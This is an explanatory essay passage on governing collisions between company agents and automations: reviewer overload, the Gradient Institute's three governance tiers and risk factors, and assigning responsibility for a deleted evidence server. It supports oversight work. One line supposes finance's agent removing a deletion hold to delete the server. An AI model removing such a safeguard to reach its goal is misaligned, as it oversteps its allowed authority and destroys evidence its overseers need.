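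Too many questions can also make human review less effective. If ten agents each stop to ask three times a day and each answer takes ten minutes, someone spends five hours a day answering. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer, slowing or pausing less important agents when the load exceeds it, and mixing known errors into the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

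If a security agent had to stop whenever someone reversed its changes, an intruder could disable it by reversing one. Security agents therefore need permission to repeat certain reversible actions, such as isolating a server, while they wait for an answer. Other agents should remain stopped if nobody replies, unless the delay would do serious harm.

### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

The most detailed official guidance on these questions is the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It sorts groups of agents into three tiers by the minimum governance the agents share. The tiers are *singular governance*, which applies inside a company, *federated governance*, where several organisations operate under agreed rules, and *open environments*, which have no central authority.

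For singular governance, the report lists ten risk factors, or conditions that make failure more likely, and suggests controls. The table below includes only some of those controls, and its last column is a judgement of whether each factor matters when two departments' agents share only a resource and exchange no messages.

| Risk factor | Example of a control | Does it matter here? |
|---|---|---|
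| Agents pass each other free text | Messages with fixed fields | No |
| No agent checks the result against the overall task | A final check against the original request | No, because they have no common task |
| Agents share a model and its blind spots | Different models | Yes |
| Agents tend to agree with each other | Blind voting | No |
| Models learn to serve one user at a time | Separate working memory for each user | Only if an agent serves both departments |
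| An agent interprets an instruction differently from its author | Requests for clarification | Not in a strict collision |
| Agents delegate work to other agents | Narrower authority at each step | No |
| Information is spread over many agents | A log of the whole chain of actions | Yes |
| Agents act faster than people can review | A maximum load per reviewer | Yes |
| New behaviour emerges from interaction | Tests of the whole system in stages | Yes |

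Only four of the ten clearly apply. Most of the others concern agents that work together on one task. The factor that best describes a cross-function collision is *substrate coupling*, in which agents affect each other through a shared environment whether or not they account for each other. But Reid and colleagues list it under federated governance, along with the exhaustion of shared resources, for which they suggest quotas, prices or rationing, and automatic brakes that slow or stop agents when total use is too high.

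The report also says that an "organisation" in the federated tier can be a division or even a team. By that definition, finance and security are two organisations, so their agents fit the second tier as well as the first. The report's example of exhaustion, a team of agents that uses up one organisation's daily allowance of requests to an outside service, would also fit the first tier. Both chapters are therefore useful to a company, which faces many of the federated risks but also has executives who can order both departments to change.

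A bigger limitation is that the report covers only failures between two or more agents built on language models. The case of the deleted server falls outside its scope because security used an ordinary script. If security replaced the script with an agent that isolated servers just as the script did, the case would fall within scope, even though the evidence would be lost in the same way. The best-documented collisions involve conventional automation on both sides, so a company that applied the framework only to its agents would miss them.

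The framework may also be ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms including insurers, financial companies and online marketplaces in mid-2026, had not yet seen any organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. However, agents could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and these unplanned interactions are the most likely to cause a collision that no owner expects.

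### Who is responsible

Reid and colleagues use the term *diffuse causation* for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Investigators can attribute such harm only to the group of agents as a whole. The deleted server fits this description, apart from the script. Four different parties could plausibly be responsible.

| Answer | In this case | What they could have done | What they lacked |
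|---|---|---|---|
| The last to act | Finance, through its cost agent | Checked whether anyone needed the server | Any sign of an investigation |
| The owner of the resource | Operations, if it runs the server | Protected the server from deletion | News that security had isolated it |
| A platform team, which runs the company's cloud accounts | The administrators of the account | Provided a hold that blocks deletion | Authority to put evidence before savings |
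| An executive over both functions | Perhaps the chief executive | Decided which goal comes first | Knowledge of the two rules |

Blaming the last automation to act is simple, because the log shows which one it was. The rule also gives teams a reason to be careful with permanent actions, so it makes some sense for deletions. But the order can be a matter of chance. In the case of the two replicas, finance's agent acted 20 seconds after operations' agent, and a slightly different delay would have shifted the blame to operations. The rule also rewards a team for acting first and leaving the risk to the next one.

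The resource's owner is a better choice when that owner is clear and controls access to the resource. Operations, for example, could have asked which automations were allowed to delete its servers. Choosing the owner works less well for a shared budget, which may have no single owner, or for processor use, which nobody thinks of as something to own.

A platform team can see more of the company's automations than any department can, and it can enforce a rule on all of them at once. If it were responsible for every collision, though, its safest course would be to refuse most requests for access. It would also have to settle disputes between departments without the authority to do so.

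Only an executive above both departments has the authority to decide that an investigation justifies two more weeks of server costs. But no executive can study all 780 pairs that 40 automations make, so responsibility for every pair would be mostly nominal. An executive can reasonably be responsible for ensuring that every automation has a named owner, that the most harmful conflicts have a priority rule, and that someone can be reached to settle the rest.

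Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. They also recommend linking each agent's identity to a named person and not letting agents share accounts, because otherwise the log may not show whose agent acted. The agent can't be held responsible, since nobody can sanction it.

With the hold in place, the duties would be clear enough to assign:

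- If the company had no way to place a hold, the executive answers for the gap.
- If security isolated the server without placing a hold, security answers.
- If the account deleted the server despite the hold, the platform team answers.
- If finance's agent removed the hold in order to delete the server, finance answers.

In the case as first described, the company had no holds and no priority rule, so the first answer applies. Security and finance still have to change their automations, but neither neglected a duty it had been given. Once teams have those duties, a similar loss would usually be one team's error, and that team's records would show it.

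The company can test the arrangement before a collision occurs. It can isolate a spare server, add it to the cost agent's list and check whether the account blocks the deletion. It can then have an agent report a conflict at three in the morning and see who responds.
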